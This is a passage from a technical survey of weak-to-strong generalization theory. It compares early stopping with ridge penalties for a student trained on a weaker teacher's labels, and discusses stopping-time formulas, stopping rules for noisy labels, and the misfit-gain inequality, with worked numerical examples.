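| Trained to convergence, r = 1/7.3 | 88.0% | 6.8% | 0.044 |
| Stopped at t = 7.3, no penalty | 99.9% | 7.0% | 0.011 |

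The best ridge student removes 79% of the teacher's error, and the best early-stopped student removes 89%. A fully trained student can therefore achieve most of the gain.

A more flexible penalty removes the remaining difference. Ali and colleagues prove that a student stopped at time t is the exact minimizer of a loss whose penalty varies by direction, with strength λ/(exp(λt) − 1). At t = 7.3 this is 0.0007 in the fast direction and 0.132 in the slow one. A student trained to convergence with these two penalties would also have an error of 0.0106. Such a penalty can therefore produce any predictor that early stopping can, but early stopping applies the different strengths without anyone having to calculate them.

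Ordinary ridge is also enough for the square law in linear networks, where Medvedev and colleagues proved that a stopped student's error is of order L², with L the teacher's error. Suppose the target is a single coordinate. Orthogonality fixes the teacher's coefficient there at 1 − L and the sum of its squared slow coefficients at L(1 − L). In their main example the slow eigenvalues are 1/m, where m is the teacher's width. A ridge student with r = L then has an error of at most

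(2L)² + L/(mL)².

Since L is of order 1/√m, the last term is of order L³, so the ridge student's error is also of order L².

### How far apart the two methods can be

Ali and colleagues proved that gradient flow stopped at any time t has at most 1.6862 times the error of ridge with r = 1/t. This holds for any inputs and true weights if the model is linear, training starts at zero, and the labels are the true values plus uncorrelated noise of equal variance. The error here is either the squared distance from the true weights or the prediction error on the training inputs. For prediction error on new inputs, they proved the bound only on average over true weights that have the same expected size in every direction.

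The proof needs two inequalities. Writing x for λt,

exp(−x) ≤ 1/(1 + x) and 1 − exp(−x) ≤ 1.2985 × x/(1 + x).

The first means that the stopped model misses no more of the truth than the ridge model. The second means that it fits at most 1.2985 times as much of the noise, and squaring that factor gives 1.6862.

The bound doesn't carry over automatically to a teacher's labels, because a teacher's mistakes aren't independent noise. Suppose that in a direction with eigenvalue 1, the true coefficient is 1 and the teacher's is 2. A ridge student with r = 1 halves the teacher's coefficient and has zero error, while a student stopped at t = 1 has a coefficient of 1.26, so no constant can bound the ratio of their errors. But the same proof works on average over random teachers if their average coefficient in each direction lies between zero and the true coefficient. In the two-direction example,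 the teacher and its mirror image average to (0.9, 0), which meets this condition.

When both methods are tuned as well as possible, which one has lower error depends on how the true weights are spread across directions. If they have the same expected size in every direction, the best fraction to keep in each direction is exactly the fraction ridge keeps, λ/(λ + r), so ridge does better. Its advantage is small. Ali and colleagues show that the best stopped model has at most 1.2147 times the best ridge model's error, and in one simulation the ratio was 1.0036.

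Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, use the same assumption to argue against early stopping. They prove that early stopping matches the best ridge error only in degenerate cases, and that if gradient descent includes a ridge penalty at or above the optimal strength, the error falls at every step, so there is no reason to stop early. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) similarly reports that, in simulations with 40 examples and 100 dimensions, early stopping helped only when the penalty was below its optimum.

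However, Stark and Steinberger note that their results fail if the true weights point along the direction in which the data vary most. The random-feature theorems are close to this case, since the truth lies entirely in the fastest directions. In the two-direction example, early stopping still helps at the best ridge penalty. The ridge student's error is 0.017 near t = 7.7 and rises to 0.021 at convergence.

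*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption of equal expected size. It proves that the error of suitably stopped gradient descent on new inputs is always at most a constant factor times that of ridge, under technical conditions on the inputs and a bound on the signal relative to the noise. The reverse is false. If the i-th eigenvalue is i⁻² and the truth is concentrated strongly enough in the fast directions, the error of stopped gradient descent falls like n^(−8/9) with n true labels, while the best ridge penalty can guarantee no better than n^(−4/5). Ridge does worse because it always shrinks its estimates in the fast directions too much. These results are for true labels, but they favor stopping for the same reason as the two-direction example.

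### A student that corrects its teacher's penalty

Moniri and Hassani study ridge students in a setting where the inputs vary equally in every direction, so there are no slow directions to suppress. With unlimited pseudo-labels, their student is the teacher multiplied by 1/(1 + r). Shrinking a teacher helps only if its predictions are too large, which happens when the teacher fitted noisy labels with too small a penalty.

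When the target is scaled to size 1, the teacher's best penalty is σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the label noise, d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of true labels. Moniri and Hassani prove that the student never outperforms a teacher whose penalty is at or above this value. If the teacher's penalty is lower, a student with more pseudo-labels than dimensions outperforms the teacher whenever the student's own penalty is positive and sufficiently small.

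Outperforming the teacher is harder for a student with fewer pseudo-labels than dimensions, because its training data doesn't cover some directions and it misses the part of the true signal that lies in them. The paper's error formula implies that such a student can outperform the teacher only if the teacher is under-regularized enough and the student's penalty is in a middle range.

In this example, the teacher is trained without a penalty on twice as many true labels as there are dimensions, and the noise variance is 0.8. The errors below follow from Moniri and Hassani's formulas and exclude the noise in the test labels.

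| Pseudo-labels | Student's penalty | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Half the number of dimensions | almost 0 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Half the number of dimensions | 1 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

With unlimited pseudo-labels, the student outperforms the teacher at any penalty between 0 and 8. With half as many pseudo-labels as dimensions, it does so only at penalties between about 0.26 and 3.9. If the teacher had used its own best penalty of 0.4, its error would have been 0.37, lower than any student's in the table.

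This gain can't arise in the random-feature theorems because their teachers have no excess size to remove. Moniri and Hassani also consider a student with a weighted ridge penalty, which penalizes some directions more than others. If the penalty's weights suit the target, this student can beat even an optimally tuned teacher.

### How a penalty changes the rate of improvement

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* determines when a ridge student's error falls faster than its teacher's as the number of true labels grows. It assumes that the eigenvalues and the target's coefficients follow power laws.

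The penalty sets roughly how many directions a model learns. Suppose the k-th eigenvalue is k⁻² and a model that learns only the first K directions has an error of about 1/K² from the directions it leaves out. Label noise in the K learned directions adds an error of about K/n. The total error is smallest when K is about n^(1/3), which gives an error of order n^(−2/3).

A very wide teacher with far too small a penalty learns on the order of n directions, so its noise error is of order n/n and doesn't shrink as n grows. But a very wide student trained on this teacher's labels can still reach the n^(−2/3) rate, given at least on the order of n pseudo-labels and a suitable penalty. Ignoring constants, the student learns 10 directions with an error of 0.01 when n is 1,000, and 100 directions with an error of 0.0001 when n is a million.

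No method trained directly on the n true labels can achieve a better rate for this class of targets. In the paper's simulations, with 20,000 dimensions and 25 runs per setting, the teacher's error stayed flat while the tuned student's error fell at the predicted rate. When the teacher was optimally tuned, no student improved the rate, which is consistent with Moniri and Hassani's result.

The paper also finds faster rates for students of narrow teachers trained on clean labels, so the teacher's errors don't have to come from label noise. This result requires the student to be wider than the teacher and the target to be smooth enough. The improvement disappears if both models have unlimited width or if the student has unlimited pseudo-labels. Because the paper adds its penalty to a sum over examples, the penalty becomes irrelevant with unlimited pseudo-labels, and only the student's width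 then limits how closely it copies the teacher. The framework doesn't directly cover early stopping, which the paper leaves for future work.

### Training on each example once

In the results discussed so far, training time and the amount of data have been separate quantities. In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a student that takes a single gradient step on each pseudo-labeled example, so training for longer requires more data.

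The sum of the step sizes plays the role of t. Wu, Zhang and colleagues halve the step size at regular intervals, and with n examples and an initial step size η, the total comes to about

t = 2ηn / log₂ n.

With η = 0.01, about a thousand examples give t = 2 and about a million give t = 1,049. If we ignore the randomness of individual steps, the student in the two-direction example would do best after about 4,400 examples and would match its teacher almost exactly after a million.

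The proof assumes that both models can represent the truth, which lies in a limited number of leading directions. Under these conditions, the student's expected error is below the teacher's for every n above some threshold. This is consistent with the copying argument, since the gain can stay positive while tending to zero as n grows. The student can also use a smaller η when it has more data, so it can train on more examples without increasing t.

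Their theorem on the best stopping point balances two kinds of noise. The student inherits all of the teacher's noise in the directions it has learned and only a small part in the others. If the eigenvalues fall like k⁻² for both models, the teacher's error falls like N^(−0.5) with N true labels, and the optimally stopped student's like N^(−0.9), up to logarithms. For N = 10,000 and a truth that lies in 10 directions, the teacher learns about 100 directions and the student does best with about 16, ignoring constants. The student gains this advantage without extra capacity, by stopping before it learns the many directions in which the teacher has only noise.

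One pass over fresh data can also behave very differently from repeated passes over a fixed sample. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues construct a family of problems with n true labels in which gradient descent on the whole sample has error of at least order n^(−0.2) no matter when it stops, while a single pass reaches order (log n)/n. Theorems about gradient flow on a fixed sample therefore don't automatically apply to one-pass training.

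### Random label noise

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, determine when gradient flow with a fixed kernel does best with no penalty and no early stopping, so that it fits every wrong label. In their model, a fraction ε of the training labels are random and the rest follow a linear rule. The number of examples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

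The kernel has a linear part of strength μ₁², which can learn the rule, and a higher-order part of strength μ⋆², which lets the model memorize individual examples. Memorizing an example has almost no direct effect on predictions for new inputs. But the higher-order part also shrinks the linear part of the prediction, just as a ridge penalty would. At interpolation, the model keeps a fraction

s / (s + μ⋆²/μ₁²)

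of the linear part in a direction where the training inputs have variance s. An interpolating model can therefore have a built-in penalty even if its loss contains none.

Early stopping helps exactly when this built-in penalty is too weak, which means that

μ₁/μ⋆ > (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)^(−1/2).

The threshold is 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and 0.44 when half are. At or below it, the error keeps falling until interpolation. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of examples per dimension, but the benefit of stopping early does. For one kernel that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová examined, the contours of this benefit ran from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

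At the threshold, the interpolating model has the lowest error of any kernel and stopping time considered. Above the threshold, a ridge penalty can supply exactly the regularization that the built-in penalty lacks and reach the same optimum. Early stopping never reaches this optimum, though it comes close if the weights start at zero.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also trained image classifiers on 5,600 correctly labeled cats and dogs and 1,400 automobiles with random labels. Late in training, small or shallow networks and models with fixed features got worse at telling cats from dogs. Large, deep networks performed best after they had fitted all the random labels.

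Unlike random label errors, a teacher's mistakes depend on the input. A model can only memorize random errors one at a time, but it can learn a teacher's mistaken function and apply it to new inputs. The threshold must therefore depend on the amount of data when the labels come from a teacher. If the teacher's mistakes were quadratic functions of the input, they would probably act like random noise for a student with about as many examples as dimensions. With many more examples, the student would start to copy them.

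### Starting weights and the clock

An ordinary ridge penalty pulls the weights toward zero, which erases the information in the student's starting weights. The logistic-regression student from the earlier example starts with 80% accuracy and learns from a 70% accurate teacher. With a ridge penalty, its loss has a single minimum, which by symmetry is a multiple of the teacher's weight vector. The fully trained student therefore makes the same decisions as the teacher, whatever the strength of the penalty.

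If the penalty instead grows with the distance from the starting weights, the minimum is a mixture of the starting weights and the teacher's. As the penalty weakens, this mixture turns along the same arc as gradient flow, so the best penalty gives the same accuracy as the best stopping time. A penalty can therefore preserve prior knowledge just as well as early stopping, but only if it is centered on the starting weights.

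For smooth convex losses in general, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues cite a much looser comparison than the 1.69 bound, in which the weight vectors from gradient descent and the matching ridge solution can be up to 45° apart. With Gaussian inputs, two linear classifiers at that angle disagree on a quarter of inputs.

The other difference is that the gain from early stopping depends on how long the student trains. The table shows two students in the two-direction example as they train, one with no penalty and one with the ridge penalty that works best for a fully trained student.

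| Time t | Error with no penalty | Error with r = 0.033 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.193 |
| 7.3 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| 44 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.021 |
| 500 | 0.099 | 0.021 |

The student with no penalty does better than the fully trained ridge student if training ends between about t = 3 and t = 44, and worse if it ends later. A longer run or a larger learning rate can therefore eliminate the gain from early stopping, while the ridge student's error hardly changes after t = 100. But the ridge student needs a well-chosen penalty, and the best penalty, like the best stopping time, depends on the true target.

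## How long the stopping window lasts and whether it can be found without true labels

If the stopping window is long, a rough guess at the best stopping time may be good enough. Oliveira and Paquette derive a formula for the student's error at every stopping time in Medvedev and colleagues' random-feature setting, which makes it possible to calculate the window's length.

### The error at every stopping time

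A teacher with m random units captures, on average, a share

qₖ = λₖ / (λₖ + ν)

of the target's component in a direction with eigenvalue λₖ. Here ν is the number that makes the shares add up to m. A teacher with 100 units might capture nearly all of the 50 fastest directions and a little of each of several thousand slower ones. If cₖ is the target's coefficient in direction k and the squared coefficients add up to 1, the teacher's error is Σₖ cₖ²(1 − qₖ).

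The student's error at time t is the sum of a bias and a variance:

bias = Σₖ cₖ² (1 − qₖ(1 − exp(−λₖt)))²,

variance = H(t) × Σₖ cₖ² qₖ(1 − qₖ).

As in the two-direction example, the bias falls with time while the variance, which comes from the teacher's random units, rises. H(t) is the average of the squared learned fractions (1 − exp(−λⱼt))² over all directions j, weighted by qⱼ(1 − qⱼ), so it rises from 0 to 1.

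At t = 0, the variance is zero and the bias is 1, which is the error of always predicting zero. At infinite time, the bias and variance in each direction add up to 1 − q times the squared coefficient, since (1 − q)² + q(1 − q) = 1 − q. This is the teacher's error.

Oliveira and Paquette derive the formula using random matrix theory, which replaces a large random matrix with a fixed one that has nearly the same effect. Their ReLU results, like Medvedev and colleagues' exponent, depend on Gaussian universality, which here means that the ratio of each actual error to the formula's value approaches 1 as the dimension grows. Oliveira and Paquette don't prove this, but the formula closely matched their simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions.

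### From stopping too early to copying

The result of stopping at a given time depends on the target's degree, which is higher for more complicated functions on the sphere. Suppose the target has a single degree k₀ and the teacher has d^α units, where d is the input dimension. If α is at most k₀, the teacher can't learn the target, and the teacher's and student's errors both stay of order 1. If α is larger, the teacher's error is of order 1/d^(α − k₀).

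A student that stops training at a time of order d^(γ+1) log d has learned the teacher's components up to degree γ and very little of the higher-degree ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Oliveira and Paquette find four outcomes for α above k₀.

| Degree γ learned by the stopping time | Order of the student's error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below k₀ | 1 | Too early |
| From k₀ to (α + k₀)/2 | 1/d^(2(α − k₀)) | Square of the teacher's error |
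| From there to just below α | 1/d^(3α − k₀ − 2γ) | Partial improvement |
| α or above | 1/d^(α − k₀) | Copying |

For example, if the target has degree 2 and the teacher has d⁵ units and an error of order 1/d³, a student that stops after degree 2 has an error of order 1/d⁶. A student that continues through degree 4 has an error of order 1/d⁵, which is the teacher's error to the power 5/3.

Medvedev and colleagues' bound doesn't need the universality assumption, but it guarantees this kind of improvement only when α is above 2k₀. The new formula gives one whenever α is above k₀.

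### A degree-2 target in 100 dimensions

With k₀ = 2 and α = 3, the teacher's error is of order 1/d and the best student's is of order 1/d². The student learns degree 2 on a time scale of d³, and needs about d³ log d to learn it accurately enough to reach the 1/d² error. ReLU units have no degree-3 component, so the teacher's remaining mistakes start at degree 4, which the student learns on a time scale of d⁵.

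The stopping window for squared error ends before t reaches about d⁵. While t is well below d⁵, the variance is of order (1/d)(t/d⁵)², which reaches 1/d² when t is about d^4.5. From then until t is about d⁵, the student's improvement is partial.

The table shows the formula's results for 100 dimensions and a teacher with a million units, calculated with the exact eigenvalues. The teacher's error is about 0.00064.

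| Time t | Bias | Variance | Student's error as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 0.044 | below 10⁻⁸ | 6,800% |
| 10⁸ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.06% |
| 10⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.08% |
| 10¹⁰ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1% |
| 10¹¹ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 32% |
| 10¹² | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 53% |
| ∞ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 100% |

The times are large because the eigenvalues are tiny, and only the ratios between the times matter. The student's error is at most half the teacher's from about t = 26 million to t = 230 billion, a window that ends about 9,000 times later than it starts. The error is within a factor of two of its lowest value for a much shorter window, from about t = 52 million to t = 2.4 billion.

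The student at t = 10¹² counts as copying in the phase table because its error is of the same order in d as the teacher's. Its error is still only 53% of the teacher's, because the rest of the variance comes from degrees 6 and above, which take at least a hundred times longer to learn.

### Targets that mix degrees

The window can shrink or disappear when the target has parts of different degrees. In Oliveira and Paquette's first example, the target is of degree 2 except for a small fraction, c/d of its squared size, which is of degree 4. The teacher has d³ units and learns the degree-2 part but almost none of the degree-4 part.

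In high dimensions, the teacher's error is then about (0.07 + c)/d. The 0.07 comes from mistakes on the degree-2 part, which early stopping can remove. The c comes from the missing degree-4 part, which the student can't recover because its training labels contain almost none of it. The best student's error is about c/d, so if c is 0.07, no stopping time removes more than about half of the teacher's error. As d grows, the teacher's error tends to zero, but the student improves on it by at most a constant factor.

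In the second example, the target has a degree-2 part and a degree-4 part, and the degree-4 part makes up a fraction B/d⁵ of the target's squared size. The teacher has d⁵ units and can learn both parts. Its error is of order 1/d³, so the square of that error is of order 1/d⁶. If the student stops before it learns degree 4, it misses a part of size B/d⁵, which is already too large for its error to reach 1/d⁶. If it continues, it picks up the degree-4 mistakes the teacher made while fitting the degree-2 part, which are also of order 1/d⁵.

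Oliveira and Paquette prove that no compromise avoids this. Let y be the fraction of degree 4 that the student has yet to learn, w the squared size of the degree-4 target and A the squared size of the teacher's degree-4 mistakes. The student's error is at least

wy² + A(1 − y)² ≥ wA/(w + A).

The lower bound is of order 1/d⁵ because w and A both are. The best student's error is the teacher's error raised to the power 5/3, even though either part alone would allow a power of 2.

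A large improvement is available whenever the teacher can learn every part of the target, but training must stop after the target's highest degree, k₀, and before α. For late stops in this range, Oliveira and Paquette's result for a single degree shows that the error falls by a factor of only d^(2(α − γ)). This contradicts their statement that any stop in the range reduces the error by a factor of at least order d^(α − k₀). For example, with k₀ = 2, α = 5 and γ = 4, the reduction is d², not d³.

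### What the theoretical stopping time requires

For a target of a single degree, Oliveira and Paquette's stopping time is

T = (log m + log(1/L)) / λ,

where m is the teacher's width, L is its error and λ is the eigenvalue at the target's degree. In the 100-dimensional example, T is about 135 million. Anyone who knows the architecture can calculate the eigenvalues, but L and the target's degree depend on the truth.

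A guess for L that is wrong by a factor of ten changes T by 11%, because L appears only inside a logarithm. The degree of the target matters far more. Assuming degree 4 would mean stopping at about 1.4 trillion, with 53% of the teacher's error, while assuming a linear target would mean stopping at about 850,000, with about 1,200 times the teacher's error.

The stopping time in Oh and colleagues' theorem for convolutional networks likewise depends on the makeup of the data.

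### Why the teacher's labels are not enough

Two different targets can produce the same training run. In the two-direction example, the teacher is (0.9, 0.3) and the truth is (1, 0). If the truth were (0.8, 0.6) instead, it would still have size 1, and the teacher would still be the best fit its single unit allows, with an error of 0.10. The student would receive the same labels and make the same predictions throughout training.

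With the first truth, the best stopping time is about 7.3, where the student's error is 0.011. With the second, the student never beats its teacher, and stopping at 7.3 leaves it with an error of 0.345. A rule based only on the pseudo-labels and the student's predictions gives the same stopping time in both cases, so it can't be right in both. Knowing the teacher's overall error wouldn't help. Any such rule needs an extra assumption, such as the theorems' assumption that the truth lies in the fast directions.

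Even when that assumption holds, student-teacher agreement gives no obvious signal of when to stop. Under the learning-fraction formula, the misfit between student and teacher falls steadily throughout training, with no turning point at the best stopping time. The same is true on held-out pseudo-labels, so choosing the checkpoint that agrees best with the teacher means choosing the last one.

### Rules designed for noisy labels

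There seems to be no published stopping rule designed for weak-to-strong training that works without true labels. Several such rules exist for training on noisy labels, where the errors are random.

The simplest is to hold out some of the noisy labels and stop when accuracy on them starts to fall. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, prove that this identifies the best checkpoint if there are enough held-out labels and the noise is uniform, meaning that each wrong label is equally likely to go to any other class. With c classes and a fraction η of wrong labels,

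error on noisy labels = η + (1 − cη/(c − 1)) × true error.

If 36% of labels are wrong and there are ten classes, models with true error rates of 5% and 10% have error rates of 39% and 42% when measured against those labels, so the better model still has the lower error. Toner and Storkey also found the method effective in experiments with other kinds of noise, which their theory doesn't cover.

This rule assumes that, despite the noise, the correct class is still the most likely label for every input. A teacher's mistakes break that assumption, because a teacher that mislabels an input gives it the same wrong label every time. In Oh and colleagues' synthetic experiment, a perfect student would agree with about 85% of held-out pseudo-labels and a perfect copy of the teacher would agree with all of them, so the rule would select the copy. Toner and Storkey similarly warn about systematic errors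 shared by the training and validation sets.

The discrepancy principle uses the noise variance, instead of a validation set, to decide when to stop training. Training stops when the mean squared difference between predictions and labels falls to the noise variance, since a closer fit would mean fitting noise. *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms* (Celisse and Wahl, 2020) proves guarantees for this rule and for a smoothed version that gives less weight to directions that training fits slowly. When the target is easy to learn, the unsmoothed difference fluctuates too much by chance to identify the best stopping time, and smoothing reduces this fluctuation.

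Nguyen and Mücke (2026), in *A Smoothed Discrepancy Principle for Random Feature Methods and Neural Networks*, apply the test at several levels of smoothing and stop only when it passes at all of them. They prove that the error then falls at the best possible rate as the data grow, even when the target's smoothness is unknown. They also prove that the rule can choose the number of random features. In their experiments on synthetic and concrete-strength data, Celisse and Wahl's rule tended to stop too soon and varied more between runs. *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle* (2026) studies the principle for stochastic gradient descent, where it again requires knowing the noise level but not the target's smoothness.

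These guarantees assume that the noise averages to zero at every input. A teacher's error at a given input is fixed, so the proofs don't apply to pseudo-labels.

*Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) describes Label Wave, a stopping method for classifiers that requires neither held-out labels nor knowledge of the noise level. The method counts how many training examples change their predicted class from one pass through the data to the next. In the paper's experiments, this count fell while the network learned simple patterns and rose when it began to fit wrong labels, which was about when test error was lowest. Label Wave smooths the count over several passes and stops training at the first minimum. Nguyen and Mücke note that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

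In the gradient-flow model, the corresponding signal has no minimum, because the student's predictions change ever more slowly during training. But a minimum appears if each checkpoint comes a fixed percentage later than the previous one. In the two-direction example, the mean squared change between such checkpoints peaks near t = 1, falls to a minimum near t = 7 and peaks again near t = 100. At that minimum, which is close to the best stopping time of 7.3, the student has learned the fast direction and barely started on the slow one.

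This calculation suggests that the student's own training path can show a gap between learning speeds. We still couldn't tell from the path whether the truth lies on the fast side, because the low point would be in the same place if the truth were (0.8, 0.6). A student with several gaps between its eigenvalues would also have several low points to choose from.

### What a few true labels add

With true labels, we can measure the teacher's error and use it as the threshold for the discrepancy principle, stopping training when the misfit falls to that level. In the two-direction example, this happens at t = 2.0, where the student's error is 0.047, about half the teacher's. In the 100-dimensional example, it happens at about t = 45 million, where the student's error is 0.4% of the teacher's.

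The threshold doesn't have to be exact. In 100 dimensions, an estimate that is 10% too low leaves the student with 0.6% of the teacher's error, and one that is 10% too high leaves it with 12%. If the teacher's errors are roughly Gaussian, about 200 noise-free true labels are enough to estimate their mean square to within about 10%. The rule still fails if the truth is outside the fast directions. With the truth at (0.8, 0.6), for example, it stops at the same t = 2.0 and gives an error of 0.353.

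Measuring the student's error on true labels avoids that assumption, and the number of labels needed depends on how noisy they are. If the noise has a variance of 0.01, a rough two-standard-deviation test would need about 250 labels to show that the student at t = 10⁸ in the 100-dimensional example is better than its teacher. It would need about 25,000 to show that this student is also better than the one at t = 10¹⁰, because the two students' predictions are so close. A few hundred labels are therefore enough to find most of the gain, but not the best stopping time.

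If checkpoints are saved during training, one can be chosen after the run ends. *Don't stop me now* (2026) finds that a criterion that works for deciding when to end a run may not work for choosing a checkpoint afterward, and vice versa. In most of its experiments, the best criterion for choosing a checkpoint was the measure used to judge the final model. For a weak-to-strong student, that measure is error against the true labels.

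*Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) studies the related problem of how to combine several weak teachers for a given student. It distinguishes the cases that unlabeled data can settle from those that require true labels, and works out how many true labels those cases require. A similar analysis for stopping times would have to include cases like the two truths above, which no amount of teacher-labeled data can tell apart.

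## What theories of the fully trained student can and cannot say

Many theories of weak-to-strong training have no variable for training time. They define the student as the model with the lowest training loss and compare that model with the teacher. The best known result of this kind is the proof in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) that the student's gain is at least as large as its misfit. This inequality can be false for a student that is still training, and it guarantees only that the gain is at least zero for a student that ends up copying its teacher.

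### The misfit inequality

Charikar and colleagues consider a student whose fixed, pretrained representation turns each input into a list of features. Training adjusts only a function of those features, usually a final linear layer. The proof assumes that the set of functions the student can produce contains the true function and is convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. The teacher can be any function, inside or outside the set.

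With unlimited pseudo-labels, the fully trained student is the function in the set that is closest to the teacher. Call the student a, the teacher b and the truth c. For any s between 0 and 1, the function a + s(c − a) is a weighted average of the student and the truth, so it belongs to the set and can't be closer to the teacher than a is:

‖b − a‖² ≤ ‖b − a‖² − 2s⟨b − a, c − a⟩ + s²‖c − a‖².

Canceling and dividing by s gives 2⟨b − a, c − a⟩ ≤ s‖c − a‖². Since s can be as small as we like, ⟨b − a, c − a⟩ can't be positive. In geometric terms, the lines from the student to the teacher and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90°. Expanding the teacher's error then gives

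‖b − c‖² = ‖b − a‖² + ‖a − c‖² − 2⟨b − a, c − a⟩ ≥ ‖b − a‖² + ‖a − c‖².

The teacher's error is therefore at least the misfit plus the student's error, so the gain is at least the misfit.

In the two-direction example, the teacher is (0.9, 0.3) and the truth is (1, 0). If the student can instead produce only multiples of the fast direction, it ends up at (0.9, 0), with a misfit of 0.09 and a gain of 0.09. The two are equal because the student's set is a linear subspace, where the angle is exactly 90°. *Accuracy Is Not Value* shows that, for subspaces in general, the gain is the squared size of the teacher's error outside the subspace minus the squared size of the truth outside it.

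In the earlier formula for the gain under early stopping, the misfit counted against the student. The two results are compatible, because for any student

gain = 2⟨b − a, b − c⟩ − misfit.

The first term measures how far the student moves away from the teacher's mistakes, and the misfit is a penalty for any movement. Under Charikar and colleagues' assumptions, the first term is at least twice the misfit.

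### How the inequality performs in experiments

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for n pseudo-labels and a student that can get no closer to the truth than a squared distance of ε. The inequality then holds up to errors of order √ε and n^(−1/4), so reducing the second error tenfold takes 10,000 times as many pseudo-labels. The result still assumes that the student minimizes its training loss exactly.

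In their synthetic experiments, the student had an eight-layer representation and the teacher a two-layer one, and both trained only a linear layer on top. Across 100 tasks, the gain nearly equaled the misfit, as expected for a linear layer. When they swapped the two representations, the student did worse than its teacher by about the size of the misfit. A student with a large misfit can therefore do much worse than its teacher if its features are too poor to express the true function.

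Charikar and colleagues also used the inequality to choose among students of eight different teachers, picking the one with the lowest value of teacher's error minus misfit. On two of three datasets of molecular properties, this student had the lowest true error. On the third, its error was 5.00, while the best student's was 3.84. On one dataset where the choice was right, the supposed upper bound on the chosen student's error was −0.89. A squared error can't be negative, and they took such values as a sign that the additional error terms were not negligible.

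### Other losses

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the inequality to Bregman divergences. For a strictly convex function ψ, the Bregman divergence is

D(x, y) = ψ(x) − ψ(y) − ⟨∇ψ(y), x − y⟩,

which is the height of ψ at x above its tangent at y. Squared distance is one example. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A version of the 90° argument holds for all of them, so on average over inputs

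D(truth, student) ≤ D(truth, teacher) − D(student, teacher).

For classification, the reduction in cross-entropy loss is at least the KL divergence between student and teacher. This guarantee doesn't cover accuracy.

The result requires training the student to minimize a KL divergence with its predictions as the first argument. Ordinary training puts the labels first, which gives a different loss. The result also requires a convex set of models, and logistic classifiers don't form one, because averaging the probabilities from two of them doesn't generally give a third. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k classifiers, which adds an error of order √(c/k) for c classes.

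Mulgund and Pabbaraju tested this with k = 100, using GPT-2 as the teacher and three larger models from the same family as students. On all four text datasets, the larger students had larger misfits and lower test losses. However, the misfit was consistently larger than the gain, which is the reverse of the inequality. They attribute much of this to students that couldn't represent the truth. When they replaced the truth with the best strong model's predictions, the results fitted the inequality better. They also point out that their training loss is non-convex and can be hard to minimize, so some students may not have reached the minimum that the theorem requires.

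Two other papers extend the approach. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adapts Charikar and colleagues' proof to KL divergence and keeps the convexity assumption. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops convexity and the assumption that the student can represent the truth, but its bound has an extra term. If the set is convex, this term can't make the bound worse.

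Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem allows the student's training loss to be slightly above the minimum, but not by enough to cover early stopping. For squared loss, a student whose misfit exceeds the minimum by δ is within a root-mean-square distance of √δ from the fully trained student. In the two-direction example, the minimum is zero and the misfit at t = 7.3 is 0.078, so √δ is 0.28. The teacher's root-mean-square error is 0.32. Given only these two figures, the student's mean squared error could be anywhere between 0.001 and 0.35, so we can't tell whether it beats the teacher's 0.10.

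### Two theories with different assumptions about the end of training

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* assumes that the student exactly minimizes its squared loss plus a ridge penalty, on top of fixed features. Its main theorem predicts how far this student falls short of the same strong model trained on true labels. The predicted gap is the squared norm of the part of the true labels that the teacher failed to learn, after each component is multiplied by λ/(λ + β), where λ is that component's kernel eigenvalue and β is the student's total regularization, including the effect of any noise features.

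In the paper's experiments on 150 small transformers and 52 language models, a measure based on this theorem correlated strongly with the students' errors. To compute it, the researchers treated β as an adjustable number that also accounts for early stopping. The measure therefore reflects training time only through the value chosen for β, which the theory doesn't determine.

In the two-direction example, we can replace λ/(λ + β) with the learned fraction 1 − exp(−λt). At t = 7.3, the prediction gap is 0.0104, close to the student's error of 0.0106. At t = 1, the gap is only 0.004, but the student's error is 0.186. The gap is small because a student trained on true labels would also have learned little by then and would have an error of 0.135. A small prediction gap therefore implies a good student only if training on true labels for the same time would also have produced a good student.

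The bounds in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) apply to any classifier that agrees with the teacher often enough and usually gives the same label to neighboring inputs, such as paraphrases of the same film review. They don't require the student to minimize any objective.

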